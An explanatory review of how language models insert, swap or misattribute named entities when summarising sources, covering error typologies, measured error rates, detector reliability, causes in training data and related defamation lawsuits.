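# Hallucinated and swapped entities in generated text: why they happen, how they are detected, and how reliable the checks are

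## What counts as an entity error, and what does it mean to be faithful to a source?

An entity error is a mismatch between a generated text and its source that involves a named entity, meaning a person, organisation, place, date or similar item that a text refers to by name or figure. The source is the document, conversation or table that the generated text is supposed to render. These errors recur when language models summarise, translate or rephrase documents. A summary may include a person whom the document never mentions, put one party in another's place, merge two people into one, or reverse who did what to whom. Researchers class entity errors as a kind of hallucination. They are easy to miss because the sentence around a wrong name usually reads well.

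An invented court report of two sentences is enough to show all of them:

> Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss in Oslo on Monday. Judge Tanaka will hear the case.

The summary "Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez" is fluent, on topic and uses only words from the source, but the defendant appears as the plaintiff.

### How a model writes a name

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and whatever it has written so far. The program picks one token, appends it and repeats. For a source x and an output y of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

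P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

The source affects the output only through these probabilities. No step looks up the defendant's name and copies it. Suppose the output so far is "Maria Lopez sued Karl", and the model assigns 0.95 to "Weiss" and 0.02 to "Braun". A program that samples from these probabilities will write "Braun" about one time in fifty. A program that always picks the most likely token will write "Weiss" here, but it will write "Braun" wherever the model ranks "Braun" first. Once the wrong name is in the output, the probabilities of all later tokens are conditioned on it.

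Training does not close this gap, because the usual method raises the summed log-probability of the tokens in human-written reference outputs, so a surname carries no more weight than a preposition. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues pointed out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) that this objective does not necessarily reward faithfulness. One of their test articles was a BBC report on Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A fine-tuned GPT model called him "Zac Goldwin", and a pointer-generator network, an older design that can copy words from the source, called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". Both models are long obsolete, but token-by-token training is still standard.

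### Faithful, factual, both or neither

Faithfulness is the agreement of a generated text with its source, while factuality is its agreement with the real world, regardless of the source. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) provides a notation for stating faithfulness precisely. The output is split into single claims. S ⊨ c means that the source S gives sufficient evidence for claim c, and S ⊨ ¬c means that S contradicts it. An output is faithful when S ⊨ c holds for every claim in it. Paraphrases and claims that a reader can infer from the source meet this condition, but claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts do not.

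All four combinations occur. Suppose the court reporter got the day wrong and Lopez actually filed her suit on Tuesday, and suppose the judge's first name is Keiko.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the source** | Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss. | Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss on Monday. |
| **Unfaithful to the source** | Judge Keiko Tanaka will hear the case. | Maria Lopez sued Karl Braun. |

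True but unfaithful output has caused the most argument. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) give an example in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. A BBC article on asylum seekers mentioned only "Mr Juncker", but the summarisation model BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", correctly adding his title and first name. The team labelled 2,838 entities in 800 BART summaries of BBC articles. About 68% had support in the source, 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm online. The remaining 1.9% misused something from the source. Roughly half of the entities that came from outside the source were therefore correct. Maynez and colleagues had judged more than 90% of such additions erroneous, but they studied earlier models and marked stretches of text instead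 of single entities.

To tell the true additions from the false ones, Cao and colleagues computed two probabilities for each entity e, both as products over its tokens. The prior uses only c, here the rest of the summary around the entity, and the posterior uses the source S as well:

prior(e) = ∏ P(eₜ | e₁ … eₜ₋₁, c)  posterior(e) = ∏ P(eₜ | e₁ … eₜ₋₁, c, S)

False names tended to score low on both. A simple classifier that used the two scores, plus a check of whether the entity appears in the source, was 91% accurate at judging whether entities were true, compared with 81% for the appearance check alone. Both methods were about 93% accurate at judging whether the source supported an entity. This second result overstates how well the appearance check works, because Cao and colleagues had excluded the 55 entities that misuse source material. Swapping Lopez and Weiss would be an error of this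 kind, and the check would miss it because both names appear in the source.

Cao and colleagues argue that true information missing from the source can supply useful background. Maynez and colleagues also favour accepting factual additions, but concede that the field has no consensus on whether they are errors. Annotation schemes differ too. *CLIFF* (2021) has a separate label for world knowledge, so that a correct addition does not count as an extrinsic error. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) divides additions into those that an internet search confirms, those that were once accurate but are out of date, and those that a search cannot confirm. The outdated ones are a good reason for caution, since a job title that was correct when the model was trained may belong to someone else by the time it generates the summary. Another reason to require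 faithfulness is that someone who reads "Judge Keiko Tanaka" in a summary will assume that the report gave her first name. Faithfulness is also easier to check than factuality because it requires only the source and the summary, not outside evidence.

The choice of standard can outweigh everything else in a measurement. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 300 answers that a small model had given to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer. When prompted to flag anything the reference did not support, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 answers that the human annotator had accepted as correct. It flagged 40 such answers when prompted to flag only contradictions and false specifics. The stricter prompt was unsuitable because the grading was meant to assess truth. Valjakka and colleagues note that faithfulness is often the right target for summarisation.

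These differences are easy to miss because researchers use the same terms in different senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source. It later came to mean any fluent falsehood. In the paper's example, a model receives a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would mark this as a hallucination, but a researcher who tests general knowledge might mark it as correct. The same problem arises when a model silently corrects a mistake in its source. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify what it counts as true and to fix in advance which source takes precedence when sources conflict. "Factual"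 is ambiguous too, since in much of the summarisation literature a "factual error" means a statement that is unfaithful to the article.

### Six ways to get Lopez and Weiss wrong

Two classifications dominate the literature. Maynez and colleagues divided unfaithful content into intrinsic, which misrepresents material from the source, and extrinsic, which brings in material that the source lacks. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted errors by the part of the sentence that goes wrong. Their typology, known as FRANK after the dataset, draws on frame semantics, which describes an event as a predicate with a set of participants. Four of its categories matter most for names:

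- A predicate error gets the action or relation wrong: "Maria Lopez settled with Karl Weiss."
- An entity error gets a main participant, or an attribute of one, wrong: "Maria Lopez sued Judge Tanaka."
- A circumstance error gets the time, place or manner wrong: "Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss in Bergen."
- A coreference error has a pronoun or other back-reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing: "Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss. He will hear the case."

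FRANK also has categories for wrong links between statements, content from outside the article, and grammar so broken that the sentence is meaningless. The two schemes classify the kinds of entity error roughly as follows.

| Entity error | Faulty summary | Intrinsic or extrinsic | FRANK category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution from inside the source | Maria Lopez sued Judge Tanaka. | Intrinsic | Entity |
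| Substitution from outside the source | Maria Lopez sued Karl Braun. | Disputed | Entity or out-of-article |
| Invention | Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss. Erik Dahl will represent her. | Extrinsic | Out-of-article |
| Duplication | Karl Weiss sued Karl Weiss. | Intrinsic | Entity |
| Conflation | Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss, who will hear the case. | Intrinsic | Coreference |
| Role inversion | Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez. | Intrinsic | Entity |

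### Where the categories blur

Karl Braun is hard to classify because "intrinsic" has two working definitions. The first depends on whether the words come from the source. *GO FIGURE* (2020), which plants errors in correct summaries to test detectors, defines an extrinsic entity error as an entity that does not appear in the source, which makes Braun extrinsic. The second depends on whether the content contradicts the source. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls such content intrinsic, and calls content extrinsic if the source cannot verify it. The summary names Braun where the source names Weiss, so he looks like a contradiction and therefore intrinsic. Strictly speaking, even that is doubtful, because the court report does not rule out a second lawsuit against Braun. Annotators see a conflict because the summary purports to describe the same suit. The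 definitions can also disagree the other way, with the first making an error intrinsic and the second making it extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues class "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic, although by their own account the article merely fails to confirm it.

Role inversion, where two participants change places, is harder to classify. FRANK explicitly counts it as an entity error. But if the source says that Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss, an editor can correct "Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez" by swapping the names, which suggests an entity error, or just as easily by changing the verb to "was sued by", which suggests a predicate error. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, take something like the second view. Their entity-related category covers errors in the names, quantities and dates themselves, while a predicate with the wrong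 entities as its arguments is an event-related error. On that reading, even "Maria Lopez sued Judge Tanaka" is an event-related error.

Papers also classify conflation differently. Goyal and Durrett call it entity-related, and their example is "Paul Telstra", a fusion of a lawyer named Paul Anastassiou with the phone company Telstra. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the FRANK categories to build a test for fact-checking models, produces conflations by merging two sentences and labels them coreference errors. In one example, a newspaper reports criminal charges and a district attorney does not return requests for comment; after the merger, the newspaper does not return them. The test contains 64 coreference errors, made by merging sentences or swapping pronouns. DeepSeek-V3.2, given one worked example, labelled 10 of them as coreference errors and 38 as entity errors.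 The two models that Bai and colleagues trained on their own labels got 61 and 64 right. Some of that gap is probably skill, but some of it must be familiarity with the labelling convention, since calling a merged person an entity error is hardly a mistake in the ordinary sense.

Human annotators also disagree about errors. In the FRANK study, three annotators judged each sentence. Their agreement on whether a sentence contained an error was 0.58 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the category of error was 0.39, counting only sentences that all three had marked as wrong. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, pooled nine annotated datasets and found 100 summaries that appeared in two of them with opposite verdicts on whether they contained an error. For 98 of these summaries, the two datasets were FRANK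 and the one from Maynez and colleagues.

Researchers who want to combine datasets therefore have to translate between schemes by hand. *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* (2024) did this for several schemes. It counted FacEval's "Subject Object Error" as an entity error, along with the extrinsic entity errors in BUMP, a set of summaries that people had deliberately corrupted, but it classed FacEval's "Hallucination Error" as an addition. So a name from outside the source, like Braun, could be labeled an entity error or an addition, depending on which dataset it came from. Tang and colleagues used coarser categories, noun phrase or predicate and intrinsic or extrinsic, but someone still has to decide whether a reversed lawsuit is an error in the noun phrases or in the predicate.

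A better design is to record the two properties separately. *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (2023) gives each error one label for its role in the sentence and another for whether its words occur in the source. Braun is then an extrinsic entity error and Tanaka an intrinsic one, and annotators don't have to choose between an entity category and an out-of-article category. Most published counts don't use this design. A figure for "entity errors" under FRANK includes role inversions but not wrong cities and dates, which count as circumstances. Goyal and Durrett's figure includes wrong dates but not role inversions.

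## How often do generated texts get a name or a role wrong?

There is no single rate for entity errors. The studies that counted them separately date mostly from 2020 and 2021, and the systems they examined are long obsolete. More recent studies cover better models, but most of them count wrong names together with wrong numbers or unsupported inferences. The early counts are still useful because they break entity errors down by kind.

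### Early counts by hand

Maynez and colleagues randomly selected 500 articles from the test portion of XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. For each article they collected five summaries, one from each of four neural summarisers and the BBC's own. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs, marked any words in the summary that the article did not support, and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. An error counted only if all three annotators gave at least one word the same label, so the percentages below are conservative.

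| Author of the summary | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer initialised from BERT, a pretrained model | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists' summaries were unfaithful about as often as the models'. This is largely because XSum uses the introduction to each article as the summary and the rest of the article as the source text. Journalists often put a fact in the introduction and don't repeat it below. The reference summary for the Zac Goldsmith article, for instance, dates the election to 2016, a year the source text never gives. Such details are unfaithful to the source text but presumably true.

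The extrinsic column is therefore a poor guide to how careless the models were. The intrinsic column is more informative, since all four models misused material from the article at least twice as often as the journalists did. Even some of the journalists' 7.4% may be harmless. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, and a journalist summarising it might write "President Obama". The study can't show how many of the errors involved names, because "Nigel Goldsmith" and an invented event would both count as extrinsic.

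In FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues counted entity errors separately in 2,250 summaries, some from XSum and some from a dataset of longer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They found at least one error of any kind in 60% of the summaries, with a rate of 92% for XSum and 43% for the others. Entity errors were the most common category at 36%, ahead of out-of-article content at 27%. These percentages are not shares of all errors, because the categories add up to 112%, as one summary can contain several kinds of error. If they are shares of the faulty summaries, as the layout of the table suggests, then about 22% of all the summaries contained an entity error.

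That average hides a steep fall between generations of models. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the same calculation gives about 34% for an early recurrent network and 6% or 7% for BART, a pretrained model from 2019. (The range is there because the paper's text and its appendix give BART and another model, BertSum, each other's overall error rates.)

### Names in reports written from tables

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had three paid annotators check 21 basketball stories that neural systems had written from tables of game statistics. The stories averaged 289 words and contained 418 errors, about 20 each. Of these errors, 105, or five per story, were wrong names of people, places, organisations or days of the week. Thomson and Reiter estimated that a sports story would need to contain less than one error of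 any kind to be publishable.

Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, prepared a larger set of 60 stories for a competition between error-detection methods. The error rate was almost the same, with 317 wrong names. Of these, 162 were teams, 128 were days of the week and only 21 were players. Many of the errors arose because human-written game reports often end by announcing the next fixture, and the systems reproduced this pattern although their tables contained nothing about that fixture. The opponent and day they generated were usually wrong, so name errors rose sharply in the last sentence.

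For these counts, Thomson and Reiter used a different standard from the summarisation studies. They judged each statement against what really happened, not against the table. A correct guess about the next opponent was therefore not an error, though it would be under a faithfulness standard. The total also depends on a rule for ambiguous cases. Suppose Lou Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, while Solomon Hill had 30 points and 6 rebounds. The sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds" then contains either one wrong name or two wrong numbers. Annotators had to choose the reading with the fewest errors, so they would mark the name as wrong. Even with this rule, they didn't always agree. One story described the performance of "Dwyane Dragic", who does not exist. Two annotators changed him to Goran Dragic, which left seven errors in the sentence, and the third changed him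 to Lou Williams, which left nine.

The stories also contained errors in which the name was right. One example reads: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the Phoenix Suns, the opposing team. Thomson and Reiter call this a context error. They found 51 of them in the 60 stories, and 50 involved players. Misleading statements about a player's team or status were thus more than twice as common as wrong player names.

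The newest of the three systems, which grouped statistics by player or team before writing, made the fewest name errors but the most context errors. It averaged 4.7 name errors per story, against 5.3 and 5.9 for the older two, and 1.7 context errors, against 0.6 and 0.3. Three systems are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that fewer wrong names do not always mean fewer wrong roles.

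### Rates for recent models

The best-known running count of unfaithful summaries is the hallucination leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection. Vectara gives each model the same private set of articles, with instructions to summarise them using only the information given and to infer nothing. Its own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that count as hallucinated. This rate excludes refusals, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model agreed to summarise.

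In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles because the leading models' scores had become too similar. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are technically complex. They come from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Hallucination rates rose as a result, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Longer and more complex articles generally produced higher rates. These figures are for 2025 models and may not hold for later ones.

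Since a detector produces the scores, its mistakes are part of them. Let p be the true share of unfaithful summaries, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags. The measured rate m is then:

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfaithful summaries (s = 0.8) and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones (f = 0.05). It would flag about 7% of the summaries from a model that is unfaithful 3% of the time, and 12.5% from a model that is unfaithful 10% of the time. The second model's true error rate is more than three times the first's, but its measured rate is less than twice as high. If the detector also raises more false alarms on one model's style than on another's, even the ranking can be wrong. Estimating s and f requires summaries labelled by people, such as those in FaithBench.

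In *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) ran their detector over 630 bullet points from generated summaries. It flagged 25 (4.0%), and a human checker confirmed only 15 of those (2.4% of the total). The true rate could be higher, because the checker reviewed only the flagged points. The team also examined 20 cases in which human annotators and GPT-4 had disagreed. The humans were wrong in 11, and in ten of those they had overlooked an error.

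None of these figures measures name errors separately. Vectara publishes one verdict per summary, so swapped people could account for most of a model's 10% hallucination rate or none of it.

### Who said what

A summary of a conversation can invert roles by crediting one speaker with another's words. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate category of error, speaker misattribution. They had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 chats between a person and an AI assistant, and gave each summary to two annotators. In their example of the error, the person says that a recipe sounds very yummy, and the summary attributes the remark to the assistant.

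The annotators found at least one hallucination at the level of speakers and turns in 24% of the summaries. This category covers misattributed speakers, turns reported in the wrong order, and assumptions about a speaker's identity, though they found none of the last kind. At most 24% of the summaries therefore misattributed a speaker. The annotators were strict, and by their standard 70.3% of the summaries contained a hallucination of some kind. But these chats had only two participants, labelled "Human" and "Assistant". There are many more chances to confuse speakers in a meeting of eight people, so the misattribution rate may be higher than 24% in other settings.

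This scheme divides other entity errors among several categories. Replacing "mushroom" with "tofu" in a recipe request counts as a changed meaning. Naming the wrong streaming service for a programme counts as a wrong link, even if the conversation mentions both the programme and the service. We therefore can't work out the total for substitutions or conflations from the results.

Ramnath and colleagues also tested whether language models could count the errors. They prompted four models to grade the summaries as LLM judges and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries and the share of sound ones that a judge classifies correctly. Guessing scores 50%. For speaker misattribution, the judges scored from 59% (Qwen2.5 32B) to 73% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). For changed meaning, the best judge, GPT-5, scored 55%. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges accepted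 shifts in meaning that the annotators had penalised. Using any of these judges instead of the annotators would have produced different error rates.

### Japanese news summaries

Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026), in *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization*, also used BBC articles, but they removed the XSum artefact by restoring the headline and opening paragraph to the source text. GPT-4o and two smaller models specialising in Japanese, Swallow and LLM-jp, each summarised 130 articles. Six annotators labelled the 1,938 summary sentences as faithful, intrinsic, extrinsic or a paraphrase error, meaning a rewording that shifts the meaning without adding or contradicting anything outright.

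| Sentences labelled | GPT-4o | Swallow | LLM-jp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 483 | 490 | 539 |
| Intrinsic error | 43 | 68 | 40 |
| Extrinsic error | 21 | 17 | 25 |
| Paraphrase error | 30 | 11 | 3 |

Intrinsic errors outnumber extrinsic ones by more than two to one, the reverse of what Maynez and colleagues found. Restoring the top of the article probably explains part of the difference, but the models, the language and the length of the summaries also differ. If the pattern holds for other recent models, it matters for names, because intrinsic errors tend to misplace people and organisations that are in the source. In one example, a woman follows a man named Lewis home and calls the police, who question him, but in the summary, the woman questions him.

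The table does not give natural error rates, because Tanaka and colleagues kept an article only if GPT-4o suspected an error in at least one of its three summaries. They wanted enough errors to test detectors on. The filter also weakens their conclusion that the models' errors were nearly independent. It removed many articles that all three models had summarized correctly, which would make their errors look less related than they are.

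Annotators could disagree even about a plain substitution. An article reported that a story was trending on Weibo, "the Chinese version of Twitter". The summary instead named WeChat, a different service whose Chinese name differs from Weibo's by one character. Two annotators called this extrinsic, two called it a paraphrase error and two called it faithful, so the sentence received no final label, and a count based on the final labels would leave this entity error out. Tanaka and colleagues think that annotators who did not know the two services may have taken one name for a rewording of the other.

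The studies' closest categories to an entity error are as follows.

| Study | Closest category | Why it is not a count of entity errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | None | Sorts errors only into intrinsic and extrinsic |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Entity error | Excludes wrong places and dates, and classes some outside names as out-of-article content |
| Thomson and Reiter | Name error | Excludes players placed on the wrong team by context, and accepts lucky guesses |
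| Vectara | None | Gives one verdict for the whole summary |
| Ramnath and colleagues | Speaker misattribution | Covers speakers only, and not the people or things they mention |
| Tanaka and colleagues | None | Sorts errors into intrinsic, extrinsic and paraphrase |

### Why 55% and 5% can both be right

Two published figures on names differ widely because they count different errors. In the 2021 annotation for *CLIFF*, over 55% of intrinsic errors involved named entities, whether or not the source contained those names. Wang and colleagues attributed only 5% of intrinsic errors to new entities, meaning names that the source does not contain. "Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez" would count towards the first figure but not the second, because both people are in the court report.

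The second figure could hardly have been large, because intrinsic errors mostly rearrange what is in the source. However, Wang and colleagues count an error as intrinsic whenever the source is enough to show that it is wrong, so a name that isn't in the source, such as Karl Braun, can also count.

The sample was also small. Two members of the team read 500 outputs from company and benchmark systems, including ChatGPT, and found 34 with hallucinations. Unless those outputs contained several errors each, 5% is only one or two cases. The finding therefore isn't evidence that entity errors are rare. It does fit Wang and colleagues' narrower conclusion that a detector looking only for unfamiliar names will miss most intrinsic errors.

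### Two lawsuits

Mark Walters, a radio host in the US state of Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023 over ChatGPT's summary of a legal complaint, which a journalist, Frederick Riehl, had requested. According to a Taiwanese outlet's overview of such disputes, 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group and described him as its chief financial officer. Walters had never held that post, and the complaint made no such accusation. The summary was both unfaithful to the complaint and false, and anyone who had the complaint could have detected the error without further research.

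The Superior Court of Gwinnett County ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025. It found that Riehl had not believed the output and that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had been harmed. None of these grounds depends on the summary being accurate.

The same overview includes a dispute that resembles role inversion. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, complained in 2023 that ChatGPT had described him as convicted and jailed in a bribery scandal that he had in fact exposed. Hood threatened to sue but dropped the plan, mainly because of the cost. The error is one of factuality, because ChatGPT was not summarising a given document.

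James Keene, an author and, by his own description, a former FBI operative, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries it displays with search results. The suit is still open, and his claims are unproven. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the amended complaint of October 14, 2026 alleges that in May 2025 Google stated that Keene was serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. The complaint says that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. If so, the first output was unfaithful to the source it cited. It may have attached another prisoner's sentence to Keene's name, but the reported allegations aren't enough to tell whether it did that or invented the sentence.

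Keene says he first complained to Google on May 27, 2025, and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI. He alleges that an Overview repeated the life sentence in June 2026, this time placing him in Butner, North Carolina, and that others made false statements about drug and gun dealing as late as September. The repetition matters legally because the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. Google has argued that AI Overviews are not statements of fact and pointed to a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes". In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to proceed, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it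 in mid-October.

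## Why does a model write a name that the source does not contain?

The court report mentions neither a Karl Braun nor a judge called Keiko, so a model that writes either name must have got it from its weights. One cause is training on reference summaries, which often name people the source omits, so the model learns to add names. Training also creates associations, such as one between a surname and a country, that make some words likely whatever the source contains. Finally, the facts stored in a model's weights, called its parametric knowledge, may override the source when the two conflict.

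Capable models now seem to add outside information less often than they garble the source. *HALoGEN* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, examined 100 hallucinated statements from model summaries by hand. In 83% of cases the model had garbled something in the source, and in 17% it had introduced an outside fact. One small model, OLMo 7B Instruct, produced 11 of the 17 additions. The statements covered every kind of fact, so the proportions for names alone could differ.

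### Reference summaries with extra names

Suppose a training pair consists of the court report x and the reference summary "Judge Keiko Tanaka will hear the case." The loss on the first name is:

−log P("Keiko" | "Judge", x)

The model cannot reduce this loss by copying from x, because x does not contain "Keiko". It can reduce the loss by memorising this pair, by storing the judge's full name, or by learning that summaries in this collection give first names even when the articles don't. A model that has learned this last pattern will also give first names for other judges, including those whose first names it has never seen.

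Cao and colleagues counted about 150,000 training pairs in XSum in which the summary names an entity absent from the article, and only about 50,000 in which it does not. They also varied the mix of these two kinds of pairs, and noisier training data led to fewer factual entities in the output. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the suspected cause directly.

Reference summaries in other collections also contain unsupported content. *SummVis* (2021), a tool for comparing summaries with their sources, includes an example from the CNN and Daily Mail data in which three of four models named people who do not appear in the article. The reference summary did too, mentioning a "Timothy Winslow". The paper suggests that the models may do this because some kinds of article, such as those in the first person, regularly come with summaries like this one. *Tackling Hallucinations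 in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) reports content that the chart did not support in 20 of 50 reference summaries. Of 50 summaries by one of the paper's models, 18 contained unsupported content and none contradicted the chart.

Fine-tuning can lead a model to add names that the source does not contain, and journalists' names are the clearest example. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, had several models summarise altered newswire articles. Models fine-tuned on BBC articles often credited the text to BBC contributors, and models fine-tuned on CNN articles credited it to CNN contributors. Over 13,660 inputs, BART fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC articles, named Farai Sevenzo 352 times. Many of its summaries opened with "In our series of letters from African-American journalists". BART fine-tuned on CNN and Daily Mail articles named Bob Greene 69 times and David Frum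 53 times. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the difference must come from fine-tuning.

Removing the source article can help show where a summariser's words come from. If the summariser predicts the same next word without the article, the article was probably not the reason for the prediction. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) applies this test to summarisers and the pretrained models they were fine-tuned from. On XSum, the predictions that came from fine-tuning often completed word pairs that are very common in the training summaries. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the pretrained model sometimes predicted the right word with high confidence without the article or any training in summarisation. The researchers concluded that the model had probably memorised some of the articles along with their summaries.

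A name can be easy for a model to predict even when the source does not contain it. Loss truncation is based on the assumption that such names are hard to predict, so it drops the training examples with the highest loss, which should be the noisy ones. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) reports that BART trained on XSum this way wrote fewer unsupported entities, but many remained because noisy references did not always have a higher loss than clean ones.

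### Names that suggest a nationality

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, measured one such guess, in which a model infers a person's nationality from their name. They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people and replaced each person's name with the name of someone from another country, leaving the rest unchanged. In one biography, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described a former athlete from France who had been French 100-metre champion five times, but BART wrote in its summary that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

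A summary counted as an error if it gave the nationality associated with the inserted name instead of the one in the text. Ladhak and colleagues also tested the pretrained models, before any fine-tuning, by having them fill the blank in "[Name] is a citizen of ___". The table shows the results of both tests for BART and PEGASUS, another summarisation model of the same period.

| Origin of the inserted name | BART: wrong nationality in summary | BART: nationality guessed from name | PEGASUS: wrong nationality in summary | PEGASUS: nationality guessed from name |
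|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 54.5% | 1.4% | 18.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 71.2% | 4.6% | 44.0% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 35.3% | 1.6% | 15.7% |

The more reliably a model could guess a nationality from a name, the more often it wrote that nationality into a summary. The rank correlation across countries was about 0.8 for both models. African names fit this pattern less well. BART guessed their nationality more than twice as often as it did for names from the Americas, but the error rates for the two groups were similar.

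All the names in the original test came from Wikipedia, so the models might have memorised facts about the people. Ladhak and colleagues therefore repeated the test with names from other sources. BART still gave the wrong nationality for 26% of Chinese names and 32% of Vietnamese names, compared with averages of about 16% and 33% in the original test. For these names, an association with the name itself is enough to cause the error. But the German rate fell from about 12% to 4%, and the French rate from about 18% to 2%. Ladhak and colleagues emphasise that the regional pattern persisted, but the fall suggests that memorised biographies had caused many of the errors for European names.

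Fine-tuning affected how often the errors occurred but not which names they affected most. PEGASUS made fewer errors, probably because it copied longer stretches of the article. BART also made fewer when Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned it on CNN or *New York Times* articles instead of XSum. Training only small added modules, called adapters, cut its overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%. Asian names remained the worst affected in every version, possibly because Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese are each associated with one country, while Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania. Ladhak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

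Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, tried to weaken such associations during fine-tuning. Their method distorts the vectors e that represent the article inside the model. It shifts them in the direction that most increases the loss L, by an amount ε:

e′ = e + ε · sign(∂L/∂e)

The model then has to produce the same reference summary from the distorted vectors, which should make it less sensitive to small cues such as a name. On the test by Ladhak and colleagues, BART's rate of wrong nationalities fell from 5.6% to 1.8% overall and from 13.4% to 4.4% for Asian names. But its ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference, also fell from 43.5 to 40.0.

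However, Gupta and colleagues' baseline, an ordinary BART model, had an error rate of 5.6%, less than half the 12.9% that Ladhak and colleagues reported, so seemingly minor differences in set-up matter a great deal. Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, had a rate of only 0.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, and the new method barely changed it. Gupta and colleagues credit the instruction training, though Flan-T5 may also just copy more from the source. None of the models in either study has the decoder-only design of most current large language models, so the rates are of historical interest, but the mechanism may still operate in newer models.

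A model can also associate a name with one particular person. To study gender bias, Steen and Markert changed the first names, titles and pronouns in 683 newswire articles but kept the surnames, making 20 versions of each article. The summaries sometimes restored the original name or supplied a first name that the article did not give, as happened with Mikhail Gorbachev, Erich Honecker and Nelson Mandela. Steen and Markert checked the names that Llama 2 had added and could explain most of them by one of these two routes. Such additions were uncommon. The largest Llama 2 model made about 285 whose gender the researchers could classify, or roughly one for every 48 inputs.

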